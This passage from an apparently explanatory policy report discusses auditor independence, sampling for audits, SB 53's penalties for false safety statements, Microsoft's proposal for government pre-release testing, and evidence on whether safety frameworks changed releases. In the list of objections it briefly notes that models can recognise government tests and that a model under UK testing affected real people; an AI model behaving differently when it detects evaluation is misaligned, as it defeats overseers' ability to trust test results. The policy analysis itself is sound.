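Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules about who can do them would probably bring it business, but the gap in the Accord is still real. Desai warns about firms that help design a company's controls and then audit them, and about favourable reports on a narrow question that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai thinks auditors should disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and have someone independent check the quality of their work.

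No settled standard exists for auditing the dangers of frontier models, though professional bodies have begun to develop standards for AI products in general. Desai describes a new service that combines a SOC 2 examination, a common audit of how a company protects data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The service should help a business decide whether to buy an AI agent, but a regulator probably could not use it to determine whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

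Developers normally choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants more work a reason to be lenient. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90 percent of its income from AI developers might still qualify. Tarnwood could reduce that incentive by letting its board committee choose the auditor, paying a fixed fee in advance and promising to publish the auditor's summary unedited.

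Full independence is difficult in a field with so few experts. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and then ranked it third in a study, though the researchers disclosed their involvement. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law lists where its contributors work now. One writer has joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives companies' filings, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, but a strict rule against any past or future connection would leave very few people to do the checking.

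An auditor with access to only a few records can miss failures. Suppose Tarnwood claims to check the identity behind every paid account, but has failed to check one in ten. An auditor who looks at 20 accounts at random has a 12 percent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). The auditor would need to look at 29 accounts to bring that chance below 5 percent, or 299 if Tarnwood had missed only one account in a hundred.

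The auditor also has to sample chats from everyone who can use the model. An auditor who read only customers' chats would have missed the gap in Anthropic's filters on contractors' chats, however many they read. Tarnwood should therefore give its auditor a list of every way people can reach the model and a list of where its safeguards run.

### Penalties and false statements

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

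If Tarnwood reported that its model was below the hospital threshold because its testers had honestly failed to find better tools, the company would probably be safe. It would probably not be safe if it claimed to check every account after an engineer had told the head of safeguards that it didn't. Internal records therefore matter to both sides, because they show what the company knew when it made the statement.

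It is less clear how to count violations. If Tarnwood took six hours to freeze a model instead of the four it promised, California might count one violation, or one for each person who used the model in the extra two hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Tarnwood's head of sales estimated that delaying the launch would cost $40 million. It would take 40 violations at the maximum penalty to cost as much, so a company that considered only money would often pay the fine.

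As of December 2026, there has been little enforcement to show how these rules work. The EU has had the power to impose fines and demand documents for only four months. California's complaint against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack does not cite SB 53 in its caption. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general federal ban on deceptive business practices, which a false safety claim could violate even if the company is too small for SB 53's penalties.

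The most direct US intervention in a release did not depend on a safety framework. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend it under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A government with that power can act quickly, but a developer can't prepare for its decision as it can for a published threshold.

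Critics of penalties for broken promises worry that companies will respond by promising less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but treats this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. The evidence so far is mixed. xAI weakened its framework without a new penalty, in August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law. Five leading companies then published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law led them to write more. But four of the five have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, so the fuller frameworks are not necessarily firmer.

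Lawmakers can limit the problem by requiring a minimum level of detail, such as the measurable risk tiers required under the EU's Code. Regulators could also treat failures that a company reports itself more leniently than those it hides. Otherwise, a developer that publishes its mistakes, as Anthropic did in 2024, gives the regulator a list of possible violations.

### Checking more than the documents

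Ziosi and colleagues defend California's "trust but verify" approach as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. Governments risk locking in bad policies if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait.

SB 53's weak point is checking what companies report. The state receives summaries and incident reports, but an official would need much more to find out whether a summary was accurate. California will mostly have to trust the companies until it builds up its capacity to evaluate models and makes sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, both of which the report lists as unfinished work.

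Microsoft goes further and wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It proposes that developers test their own models, qualified third parties assess them, and governments test for the gravest risks. Laws would also give governments authority in advance to impose stronger measures as the danger grew, beginning with demands for information and possibly ending with restrictions on computing power or stronger public control. Microsoft also wants graduated limits on AI that does AI research without meaningful human oversight.

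A government test could show whether a company's claims about a model were true, and officials may have secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private tester lacks. The proposal still faces several objections:

- **Capacity.** If each test took 20 working days, as Tarnwood's first hospital test did, one team could examine about 12 models a year for a single danger.
- **Timing.** A test before public release does nothing about a model that the company already uses internally.
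- **Reliability.** Models can recognise a government's test as easily as a company's. Government tests can also go wrong, as when a model that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing affected real people and organisations.
- **Influence.** Microsoft wants governments to build on standards that are already emerging in the industry. It develops models itself, so it would help to shape the tests that it and its competitors had to pass.
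- **Concentration of power.** Mistral's complaint about a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe could apply to a government agency too, especially if only large developers could afford the process.

Microsoft responds to the worry about influence by saying that governments would keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions. To do that, governments would need to hire enough people who understand the models well enough to disagree with the companies. Capacity is an easier problem, because a government could test only the few models that go well beyond earlier ones. Testing before extensive internal use would largely solve the timing problem, but Microsoft's proposal sets the deadline at release.

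### Whether a record has changed a release

The best evidence that safety documents affect releases is that companies have added protections when their own rules called for them. Anthropic did this with its level 3 safeguards and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.3-Codex, though both companies still put the models on sale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the level 3 standard proved feasible overall and that the company's policy encouraged competitors to adopt similar ones.

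The rules also seem to have affected how staff spent their time, though not always for the better. Holden Karnofsky wrote in a forum post also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts", which they could hardly have done unless people took them seriously.

There is much less evidence that a written threshold delayed or stopped a release. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. It released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public only in June 2026. But Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it is hard to attribute that decision to a written threshold. Anthropic also hasn't established that its November pause in general releases resulted from meeting its threshold for automated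 research. xAI released the model, and the thresholds disappeared.

Convincing evidence would have to include the original launch date, the rule as it stood before the test, the result and the new decision. Tarnwood's records contain all four, but unless the company publishes them, outsiders will know only that the launch did not happen.
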